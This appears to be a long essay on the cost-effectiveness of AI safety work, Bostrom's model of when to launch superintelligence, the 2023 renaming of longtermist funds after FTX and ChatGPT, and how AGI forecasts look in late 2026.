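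An earlier estimate was less favourable to AI safety. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, assumed that the average person was 38 and would live to 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, 7.6 billion people would lose 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in all. Assuming a 1% risk of extinction from all causes over the century, his central estimates were around $10,000 per year of life saved. That is cheaper than health care in rich countries but more expensive than the best charities in poor ones. The low starting risk explains some of the gap between Lewis's estimate and Lifland's, since cutting a 10% risk by a tenth saves ten times as many people as cutting a 1% risk by a tenth.

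### Alexander's $30 million

Alexander had considered such a comparison in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* and decided that it hardly mattered. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth the lives of about 7,000 people alive today, which GiveWell's charities could save for about $30 million. In principle, a longtermist might spend $30 million on the one-in-a-million chance while someone concerned only with the present bought mosquito nets. He doubted that this choice would come up, because nobody can reliably calculate probabilities that small and anyone with $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more.

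Lifland found the second claim far from obvious. Paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction is the same rate as paying $3 billion for a one-in-ten-thousand reduction. A proposed fund for existential risk aimed to buy that larger reduction for between $100 million and $1 billion, so the rate Alexander dismissed was only three times the top of the fund's range. Estimates like these could easily be off by a factor of three. Lifland also pointed out that people act on tiny probabilities all the time. Safety researchers go to work even though one day's work by an average researcher changes the risk by much less than one in a million.

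Lifland's own figure for AI supports Alexander more than Lifland's reply did, because it implies that $30 million would reduce the risk by about ten in a million. But the margin is only tenfold, and it could disappear if the commenters are right about diminishing returns.

Alexander answered that an ordinary person choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not consult a table of costs. He also said that, to the extent that he was a longtermist, it was because he thought human extinction would be worse than the deaths of billions of people alone. Lifland replied that if this view was a large part of someone's reason for prioritizing AI risk, their pitch should say so, especially to people deciding whether to make AI safety their career. Yglesias, whose essay had started from the needs of society as a whole, agreed that his argument did not settle which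 job a particular person should take.

### How timelines enter

Lifland divided the cost by all 8 billion people alive in 2022. One reader objected that if the catastrophe came late in the century, many of those people would already have died of other causes, so preventing it would be worth less if only they count.

The size of the effect depends on how long people alive today have left. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years and assumes, for simplicity, that everyone has the same chance of dying each year. The share of today's population still alive after t years is then e^(−t/40). Dividing Lifland's $375 by that share gives the cost per *present* life saved. The last column repeats the calculation assuming that new money achieves a tenth as much.

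| Catastrophe comes in | Share of today's people still alive | Cost per present life saved | With tenfold lower returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 78% | $480 | $4,800 |
| 40 years | 37% | $1,020 | $10,200 |
| 80 years | 14% | $2,770 | $27,700 |

A constant death rate is unrealistic. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so roughly nine in ten of those alive now should still be alive in a decade. Suppose instead that everyone dies at exactly 80 and that ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, which also leaves people with 40 years on average. Then 88% of people alive now would still be alive in 10 years, 50% in 40 years and none in 80 years. The survivors would also be older, with fewer years to lose, so a catastrophe in 10 years would destroy 77% of the years that people now alive have left, and one in 40 years would destroy 25%.

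Prevention is therefore two or three times as valuable to people alive today if the catastrophe is 10 years away rather than 40. This is the main way shorter forecasts strengthen the case for priority without longtermism, but the effect is small next to the uncertainty about tractability. It could still decide the matter if returns were ten times lower, because AI safety would then cost about as much as mosquito nets for the same benefit if the danger were 10 years away, and at least twice as much if it were 40. Shorter timelines also create a problem for Lifland's estimate, which spread $3 billion over 30 years. If AGI is 10 years away, donors have to spend the money three times as fast, and the field may not have enough trained people to use it.

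### If waiting costs lives

The argument so far has counted only the money spent on safety. Delaying AI is another way to make it safer, but people it might have cured will die in the meantime. MacAskill warned in 2022 that a pitch about the present generation could turn people into accelerationists, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how someone might reach that position. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case old age.

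His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching gives people more years on average when

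(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, because ageing turned out to be hard to stop, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. No existing treatment gives people anything like 1,400 years, so the higher limit applies only to someone who already accepts a very optimistic view of what the technology will do.

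A second model allows for waiting. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion s each year, so that a danger of p₀ today becomes p = p₀ × (1 − s)ᵗ after t years. Average remaining life is then

40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p) × 1,400

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the reward. Waiting raises the chance of success but lowers the chance of being there. Bostrom calculated the best delay for many combinations, including these:

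| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year shows why the delays are short. Waiting one year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. In that year, one person in 40 dies of other causes, which lowers the chance of living to see a successful launch by about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel in the first year, and after that the loss is larger.

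Bostrom also tried versions in which people care less about distant years or gain less from each extra century. With a 3% yearly discount, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of none. In another version, safety progress is fastest just after the first AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system, and then slows. In many of these cases, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely.

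In Bostrom's 2003 calculation, cutting the risk by one percentage point was worth more than ten million years of delay, but in the 2026 model it is worth about five or six months when the risk is 20% or less. Almost all of the difference comes from whether future people count.

The model does not make safety research less important, however. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, people can expect to live about 1,120 more years at the best launch date. If research made the risk fall by 50% a year instead, they could expect about 1,270, an extra 150 years for each person alive. Someone who accepted all of Bostrom's assumptions should therefore support heavy spending on AI safety but oppose a long pause.

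### Bostrom's disclaimers and his critics

Bostrom does not present the model as his overall view. He sets aside future generations and possibilities such as digital minds with moral status, and states that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving development into secret military projects or becoming a permanent ban. In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct view, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view and so was worth working out separately. He also said it would be misleading to read the simple model as showing that a 97% risk was acceptable.

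In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström called such caveats a "deniability clause". He held Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the one about future generations for later. By Bostrom's reasoning, Häggström, at 58, has more to gain from an early launch than most people, but he found the paper reckless. He doubted many people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also wanted a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a step, and complained that the paper doesn't mention consent.

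Other critics argued that existing people want things the model leaves out, such as a world that continues after them. Bostrom had thought people's concern for their families might roughly cancel out, since the old want more time for their grandchildren and the young want their grandparents cured. But his argument covers only relatives who are already alive. People can care about human survival as strongly as about their own health, and a view based on existing people's wishes has to include their wish for humanity to survive.

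To test how much this would matter, one commenter rebuilt the model, reproduced Bostrom's table apart from one misprint, and then supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to 6% by the formula above. So the case for haste depends on giving future people almost no weight, which few people do.

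The same commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says x could also stand for the share of the population that dies. Killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement under the simple model. Bostrom replied that the model ignores fairness, and that killing people chosen by lottery might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean average life expectancy is a poor guide to the original choice too.

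Several of the model's factual assumptions also favour speed. It assumes that everyone would benefit from success, although the richest people might get the treatments first or keep them for themselves. It treats death as the worst outcome, but an AI that obeyed a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude. It also gives little weight to the chance of slowing ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom calculated that longer pauses would become worthwhile if death rates fell sharply before the launch, but he did not estimate how likely such a fall was. He told commenters that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far.

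Some readers thought the paper made a point that safety advocates preferred to avoid. One argued that a pause would do grave harm to billions of living people by delaying cures, and that their interests should not be treated as negligible next to those of people who may never exist. Anyone who argues for AI safety by appealing to the listener's concern for their own family has to take this seriously, because someone in that family may have a disease that only faster science could cure in time.

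### If the danger never passes

Longtermists can reply that these sums leave out the largest benefit, the whole future that survival makes possible. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this benefit may be much smaller than they think, and that it shrinks as the danger grows.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − r) / r. With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4 centuries of human life, because humanity probably won't last long, compared with 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1%.

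Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, and later risks stay the same. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v / r, which is the value of one century plus everything expected after it. Multiplying the two gives

(f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

The value of a proportional reduction doesn't depend on the starting risk, r, because r cancels out. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and removing it completely is worth one century. If the reduction is a fixed number of percentage points, a higher starting risk makes it less valuable. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a 2% risk. In both cases, the people saved soon face the same danger again.

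Assuming that the future will improve raises the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as this century when the risk is 20%, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. On Thorstad's assumptions, then, high existential risk counts against the view that prevention is astronomically valuable, although people who believe the risk is high have often treated it as a reason for that view.

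The conclusion can survive if the danger is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing, an idea known as the *time of perils*. If the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% per century after that, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If the 20% risk lasts for 20 centuries instead, the same cut is worth less than half a century. Thorstad looked for reasons to expect a short period of danger followed by great safety, including the hope that humanity will grow wiser and an economic argument that richer societies spend more on safety, and found neither of these strong enough.

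Thorstad explicitly left out a third reason, that AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. For someone who expects AGI soon, this may be the most important reason. If an aligned superintelligence would make later catastrophes very unlikely, the next few decades are a short time of perils, and by his own formula, getting through them has a large value. Otherwise, most of the extra value that longtermists claim for AI safety disappears.

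This objection usually doesn't apply if only people alive today count, because a catastrophe in 2200 can't shorten an ordinary life. It does apply to anyone who expects to live as long as Bostrom supposes. A lasting 20% risk of catastrophe per century would cut the life expectancy he assumes from 1,400 years to about 340, and the highest risk worth accepting at launch would fall from 97% to just under 90%.

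## Whether the label changed because of the forecasts or because of longtermism's reputation

Several organisations that fund AI safety work dropped the word "longtermism" from their names in 2023. They mostly explained that "long-term" misdescribed dangers that might come soon. Others accused them of rebranding because the word had become an embarrassment. The order of events rules out some versions of each explanation, but it can't settle why the names changed in 2023. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major funder of longtermist work, collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT.

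### Arguments about names before FTX fell

The first label to change was "near-termist". Until 2021 Open Philanthropy divided its work into a "longtermist" half and a "near-termist" half. When it promoted Alexander Berger to run the organisation jointly with Karnofsky, it renamed Berger's half "Global Health and Wellbeing", partly because "near-termism" gave the false impression that this work gave no weight to future generations. Karnofsky's half, which included AI and pandemics, stayed "longtermist". He wrote that some key premises of the longtermist work probably wouldn't become very clear "for decades or more".

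In April 2022, Alexander complained in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that "long-termism" was becoming a larger part of the movement's branding. His examples were the Long-Term Future Fund, FTX's new Future Fund and MacAskill's forthcoming book. He preferred "existential risk" partly because it was easier to defend in public, so reputation was an acknowledged motive seven months before FTX collapsed.

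Newly shortened forecasts mattered less at that stage. Nanda made his case in February 2022, before the Metaculus forecast dropped sharply that spring, and Alexander relied on Cotra's 2020 report.

Other names were in dispute too. That spring, Forum users looked for a better word than "near-termist", and one post in May argued against "longtermist" as an identity. At the end of August, another post argued that the whole movement needed a new name. According to a comment on *Effective altruism is no longer the right name*, Yglesias had reported that some people involved were already trying to use only the initials.

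The most useful evidence from 2022 is a memo by Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that helped bring people into this work. She wrote it for a retreat in July and published a lightly edited version the following June as Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*. Many of her colleagues had come to worry about AI through effective altruism and then longtermism, and they were recruiting newcomers by the same route. Zabel thought that if they all forgot how they had got there, few would choose that route again, and they would instead tell people that the danger was large and close. She also thought "longtermism" suggested sustainability and far-off concerns, which was "pretty misleading" for people worried about imminent technology.

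Zabel listed several changes since 2012 that made the direct approach more promising, including better arguments about AI alignment and respected institutions' poor response to COVID-19. According to bracketed notes in the published version, by 2023 the visible progress of AI seemed to her a stronger reason than the rest of the list. She had also written that she knew relatively few people working full time on AI or biosecurity who had been drawn in by existential risk alone, though she added in a note that this had seemed more true in 2022.

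None of her notes mentions FTX, but this is weak evidence that the scandal didn't influence her, since an employee of a large funder has reasons not to dwell on it. She did consider reputation. She wrote that the "PR gap" between effective altruism and existential risk had closed a lot over the previous year and might have disappeared. It's unclear whether she wrote this before or after FTX failed.

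### The book's reception

The word "longtermism" was most prominent in August 2022, when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. In his comment under Alexander's post, he described the early response as mostly positive, judging by trade reviews, interviews and magazine profiles, though he called the *New Yorker* profile mixed. The hostile reactions, many of them on Twitter, were about Elon Musk's endorsement of the book, the movement's links with billionaires and the usual objections to utilitarianism. He had seen less criticism of longtermism itself.

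MacAskill also reported that "a lot of people just hate the idea of AI risk". Some called it a tech bro issue or a doomsday cult, and people responding to his book kept raising the subject, although AI takeover was a small part of the book. He was judging the reception of his own book in its first weeks, so his account is probably generous. But if it is even roughly right, someone who cared only about public image in August 2022 had no clear reason to replace longtermism with talk of an AI catastrophe.

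Some organisations were still adopting the word. That same month Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and Giving What We Can opened a fund. *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* described it as being for people "looking to support longtermist work". Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give money away, used a different label for the fund it announced on 26 October, the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. FTX collapsed two weeks later, so the scandal can't explain that name.

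### What FTX was and what its collapse did

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, met MacAskill while studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Tiku (2022) in *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*. He went into finance to give his earnings away. His trading firm, Alameda Research, got its first staff and money from effective altruists. In *What the collapse of FTX means for effective altruism*, Burja quotes one of Bankman-Fried's executives as saying that Alameda "couldn't have taken off without EA".

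In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's assets were heavily weighted towards FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Much of Alameda's apparent wealth therefore depended on confidence in FTX. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX couldn't pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy within days. A year later, a New York court convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and money laundering (New Statesman, 2023).

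FTX's Future Fund was explicitly longtermist, though FTX's charitable foundation also gave to health and climate projects. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* reports that the fund opened in February 2022 to improve "humanity's long-term prospects" and planned to give away $100 million to $1 billion that year. Burja puts its 2022 commitments at over $160 million. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund gave just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026.

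Nick Beckstead, who had written the 2013 thesis on the importance of the far future, ran the Future Fund, and MacAskill was on its team. The fund did not expect AGI especially soon. In September 2022 it published estimates of a 20% chance by 2043 and 60% by 2100, and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed them. Cotra had forecast a considerably shorter timeline the month before.

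Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, including MacAskill, resigned on 10 November. They wrote in their letter that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that paid for their grants, and that many recipients would probably never get the money they had been promised. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes the letter.

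The scandal tied the word "longtermism" to a fraud, at least in the press. The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* quoted a columnist who thought the affair showed "nothing good" about effective altruism. In spring 2023 the journal *Radical Philosophy* published *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. MacAskill admitted that he had not heeded warnings that people could misuse his moral ideas. In November 2023 the New Statesman was still asking whether his big idea was "fundamentally flawed".

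It is harder to tell how much the collapse damaged the word "longtermism" itself. Most of the blame fell on effective altruism, and Torres had already called longtermism dangerous in 2021. Longtermism did poorly in Rethink Priorities' 2024 surveys, but nobody seems to have published the same test from before the collapse, so the surveys can't show how much the collapse contributed.

### The renamings of 2023

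The table puts the changes of name beside the events that might have caused them.

| Date | Forecasts and AI | Names and reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | Open Philanthropy drops "near-termist" |
| February–July 2022 | Metaculus forecast for weak AGI falls sharply in spring | Forum posts argue for "existential risk"; Zabel writes her memo |
| August 2022 | Cotra shortens her forecast | *What We Owe the Future* appears; the Longtermism Fund opens |
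| October 2022 | | Founders Pledge announces its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund |
| 10–11 November 2022 | | FTX fails; Future Fund team resigns |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 20 December 2022 | | The Longtermism Fund announces its first grants, under its original name |
| March–May 2023 | GPT-4; Hinton shortens his forecast in public | Pause letter and extinction statement, neither of which mentions longtermism |
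| June 2023 | | Zabel publishes her memo |
| By late November 2023 | | Open Philanthropy's recruitment team and the Longtermism Fund have new names |
| December 2023 | | Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund launch an AI-only fund |

Open Philanthropy renamed its whole "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" in 2023. Berger, by then its sole chief executive, explained in a footnote to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that the new name better reflected the view that risks from AI and biology "aren't only 'long-term' issues", because either could threaten many lives in the near future. With the word "only", Berger avoided denying that the risks also concerned the long term.

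The same review shows that Berger was thinking about reputation. He wanted "a little more independence" from the community and brand of effective altruism, which his organisation could not control. He also regretted a grant towards Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford that effective altruists used for conferences. Critics could parody it as an "effective altruist castle", and he thought it had harmed the reputations of many people who had nothing to do with it. He did not connect either concern with the portfolio's new name, but they make it hard to believe that nobody considered public image when choosing it.

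Zabel's team changed its name from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", dropping two controversial terms at once. Open Philanthropy's page for the team lists the former name but gives no reason for the change. Shorter AGI forecasts might explain why "longtermism" was dropped, but they are a less obvious reason to drop "effective altruism".

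In November 2023, Barnes attributed such changes "almost entirely" to public relations. Zabel replied that this was mostly untrue for her and noted that she had circulated her draft in summer 2022. Shorter AI timelines had since moved her a substantial way towards "global catastrophic risks", because more of her colleagues now mainly wanted to talk to people about those risks. Her account is more convincing because she wrote the draft before Barnes made the accusation.

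Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can gave a similar reply. His organisation had renamed one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks", partly because it found arguments such as Zabel's compelling. Townsend himself found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people move away from it, so he had no wish to make the change look good. Another reader doubted there was a general shift, since the Long-Term Future Fund still existed and several organisations still seemed to favour longtermist projects.

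The Longtermism Fund fits the charge of rebranding best. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), a grants report published less than six weeks after FTX collapsed, still used the original name. By late November 2023 the fund was called the "Emerging Challenges Fund", though Giving What We Can continued for a while to describe its purpose as safeguarding "the long-term future of humanity". A later description in Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* refers instead to "global security risks from emerging technologies".

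When Longview Philanthropy closed the fund in 2026, it also described the fund's launch in the new language. The closing notice, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, says Longview launched the fund in August 2022 so that any donor could support work on "extreme risks from emerging technologies". The original announcement had invited donors who wanted to support longtermist work. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the closing notice doesn't mention that the fund had been named after longtermism and promoted on that basis.

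### What each explanation leaves out

Shorter AGI forecasts can't fully explain the change of label. The new names covered pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and progress in chatbots did not bring nuclear war closer. "Long-term" had always been misleading about the timing of those two dangers. COVID-19 made a severe pandemic easier to imagine in 2020, but a funder that changed the label three years later either noticed an old inaccuracy late or had another reason to correct it.

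The FTX scandal can't explain the whole change of label either. It came too late to influence Nanda, Alexander, Founders Pledge or the original version of Zabel's memo. It also didn't make every organisation drop the words associated with it. The Long-Term Future Fund kept its name for almost four more years. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy still listed a programme called "Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing)", although the press had linked the scandal even more firmly to effective altruism than to longtermism. Open Philanthropy may have kept that name because the programme supported charities for the global poor, which critics attacked less.

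Another explanation, which neither side stressed, is that AI risk became respectable, so recruiters and fundraisers no longer needed longtermism to be taken seriously. In August 2022 MacAskill thought AI risk put people off, but nine months later senior researchers and company heads signed the statement on extinction. Berger wrote that catastrophic AI risk had become a common topic in mainstream news and that governments were considering policies that once seemed out of the question.

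The change in public opinion about AI could have led to the new name even if nobody at Open Philanthropy had shortened a forecast. Rapid progress did lead Berger to expect "more transformative outcomes from AI", but he said some of his colleagues had already expected such breakthroughs and were less surprised. Their views of AI changed less than the public's did. Choosing a name because its words have gained credibility still means choosing it with an audience in mind, but that is different from trying to avoid the old name.

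ChatGPT appeared less than three weeks after the Future Fund team resigned, and every renaming in 2023 came after both events. The delay before the renamings does little to separate the two explanations, because an organisation may take months to choose a name and redesign its website, whatever its motive. The Longtermism Fund kept its name in December 2022, which suggests, if anything, that its managers did not panic, but they may already have been discussing alternatives.

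The evidence best fits a mixture of motives. Advocates wanted a more persuasive label before either event, and several of them also thought the old one was inaccurate. AI progress made that inaccuracy more obvious and gave them a more receptive audience. FTX's collapse probably made the old label less worth defending. Given Zabel's draft, Barnes's "almost entirely" is too strong, but it would also be too strong to say that accuracy was the only reason.

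### Whether the work changed too

Open Philanthropy began to shift its priorities before it dropped the longtermist name. Its grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. In 2023, when it adopted the new name, those grants hardly grew, and the organisation focused mainly on hiring. Berger then announced in his review a plan to roughly double this spending over the next few years if the organisation could find enough good projects.

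FTX had a direct part in that plan, through money and not reputation. Before the collapse, Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to give away tens of billions of dollars. Losing it cut the total that Open Philanthropy expected donors to spend on catastrophic risks by more than half. Where it lacks better data, it assumes that the benefit of funding grows with the logarithm of the total:

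benefit = k × ln(F), so the value of one more dollar = k / F

Here F is everything donors spend on the problem and k is a constant. If F halves, the next dollar does twice as much good, because the best projects are again short of money. By this reasoning, the scandal was a reason to put more money into work on AI and pandemics. The organisation also raised its standard for grants, to avoid repeating what Berger called the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX years.

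The small Longtermism Fund was similarly consistent in what it funded. Its first round gave $70,000 to an AI research centre at Berkeley, $60,000 to a biosecurity group, $15,000 to work on nuclear weapons policy and $30,000 to Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism Team. The first three grants, 83% of the money, would fit the fund's later name just as well. By 2026 it had given more than $3.5 million to work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. If the fund's purpose had changed, grants like the one to the longtermism team would be the most likely to stop.

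The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund kept that name and started a second fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023) attributes the timing to the speed of AI progress that year and the growing concern of governments and senior academics. To show donors a track record, it lists AI grants that the same people had recommended for the older fund. ARM Fund's *Grants* promises "a similar approach" devoted only to AI.

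When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, its lead manager gave practical reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The managers thought their other work was more valuable, many more funders now supported AI safety, and unusual grants created legal and reputational difficulties for the parent charity. The lead manager did not list the reputation of the word "longtermism" as a reason. The fund's remit was still officially "broadly longtermist", but most of its money had gone to AI for several years before it closed.

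Its successor has a different remit as well as a different name. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, says that the new fund will support work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI. It will also consider projects on digital minds and "flourishing futures", though these will be a small minority. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* treats the changes in scope and staff as large enough that Giving What We Can's evaluation of the old fund no longer applies. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a comparable move in March 2025, when it began to focus more on AGI.

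Open Philanthropy also renamed its programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" on 15 October 2025, a month before it became Coefficient Giving. The new name was "Navigating Transformative AI". This time it openly gave image as a reason. Some people had wrongly concluded that it opposed AI or technology in general, and it preferred a name that described what it supported. It also wanted room to fund work on AI's benefits. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) states that its core priorities and way of judging grants would stay the same.

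For 2023, critics are largely right that the same organisations continued much the same work under new names. That alone doesn't show concealment, because correcting an inaccurate label would also leave the work unchanged. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that most of the movement's high-priority work never needed longtermism to justify it. Where that is true, dropping the word hides little. The case for concealment is stronger for any grants that only benefits to distant generations could justify, but that organisations now present to donors under a heading about catastrophes in their own lifetimes.

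Dated internal records could separate the motives. The unedited July 2022 memo would show which of Zabel's reasons, including her remark about the "PR gap", predate both FTX's collapse and ChatGPT. Minutes or emails from Open Philanthropy and Longview would show when someone first proposed each new name and whether the discussion was about forecasts, donors or the scandal. To find out whether the work changed, a researcher could count the published grants from 2021 to 2025 that are hard to justify without longtermism, such as those for shelters for rebuilding civilisation or research on values centuries from now. If their share stayed the same after 2023, funders changed how they described their purpose but not what they paid for.

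## How the short forecasts look in late 2026

Events since 2023 allow a partial check on the forecasts. AI has improved much faster than most people expected in 2020, though AGI did not arrive by the earliest of the well-known forecast dates. There is much less evidence so far about whether AI will kill or disempower people.

### The Metaculus forecast

In spring 2023, Metaculus users expected somebody to announce a system that passed the "weak" list of tests by about January 2026. Nobody did, and the question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), is still open. The median forecast was October 2027 in October 2025, June 2028 in June 2026 and September 2027 in July 2026. The forecast for the harder list also moved later and then earlier, from October 2031 in spring 2023 to June 2033 in October 2025 and November 2030 in July 2026.

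If the community's latest forecast of September 2027 is right, its spring 2023 forecast was about 20 months too early and its October 2021 forecast was about 20 years too late. Its 31 October 2022 forecast of 2028 would be the closest. Users would then have been right to shorten their forecast sharply in 2022, but would have gone slightly too far afterwards. However, the September 2027 date is itself a guess by the same community, and that guess moved by more than nine months between June and July.

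Extrapolating the trend in the forecasts worked badly. A commenter on Chris_Leong's 2023 post noticed that the forecast date for the harder list was moving about 5.5 years earlier each year. A straight line through the data put AGI on 9 October 2025. The same method put it on 31 October 2023 when applied only to forecasts since the start of 2022.

The weak question is still open, but that doesn't prove that AI lacks the abilities on the list. Somebody has to test a single system on all of them and publish the result, and a laboratory may see little point in training a model to pass as human or to explore a video game from 1984. The forecasts still contradict each other. Users expected superintelligence about 28 months after weak general AI, or around January 2030, ten months before they expected a system to pass the harder list. Only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question,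 compared with about 1,900 for the harder list, so the contradiction may partly reflect different forecasters.

### What biological anchors got right and wrong

Cotra's 2020 forecast described the early 2020s well. Progress came mainly from more compute and was regular enough to measure. She also came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Alexander traces most of her error to one input, *algorithmic progress*, the rate at which researchers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated the gain at about 200%, which means each year's algorithms needed only a third as much compute as the previous year's.

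The other inputs erred in the same direction, though by less. She left out the fact that companies would run each training job for longer, for example. Multiplying everything together, she had expected *effective compute*, which counts both the hardware and the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year in this period. It grew about 10.7-fold. The model needed effective compute to grow by roughly twelve orders of magnitude after GPT-3, and the time that takes depends heavily on the rate:

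ln(10¹²) / ln(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years

ln(10¹²) / ln(10.7) ≈ 11.7 years

With 2020 as the starting point, the slower rate gives about 2042 and the faster one about 2032. Cotra's published median was even later because she expected growth to slow after 2025. John Crox, who reviewed the forecasts in 2025, put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030.

Cotra had taken her rate mostly from a study of six image-recognition systems built between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. She then slowed the rate, because researchers could work directly on improving their results on an image test but had no such test for transformative AI. Her caution explains only part of the error, because halving every 16 months is a gain of about 68% a year, far short of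 200%. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, which by then included image recognition, because researchers have already found the simple savings on easy tasks.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges for such inputs, which made it overconfident. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

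Alexander calls Cotra's conclusion "twenty years too late", but that is also a forecast. Epoch measured how fast effective compute grew, but nobody has measured how much AGI needs. Alexander could not tell whether Cotra's weighted average of anchors gave a sensible result because the method was good or because she was lucky. Spending also cannot keep multiplying forever, and a date near 2030 requires the faster growth to continue for several more years.

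### What AI systems can do now

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task it can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) says METR reported 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, almost two working days. Cotra predicted in January that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that was clearly too low. A model that succeeds only half the time is still too unreliable for many jobs.

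AI has solved mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, lists results by OpenAI's Astra. The model settled a central open question in the study of symmetry by showing that non-sofic groups exist, and it disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture. In July, several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where every model had failed the hardest problem a year earlier.

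AI has also become better at learning unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of new puzzle games whose rules players must discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning.

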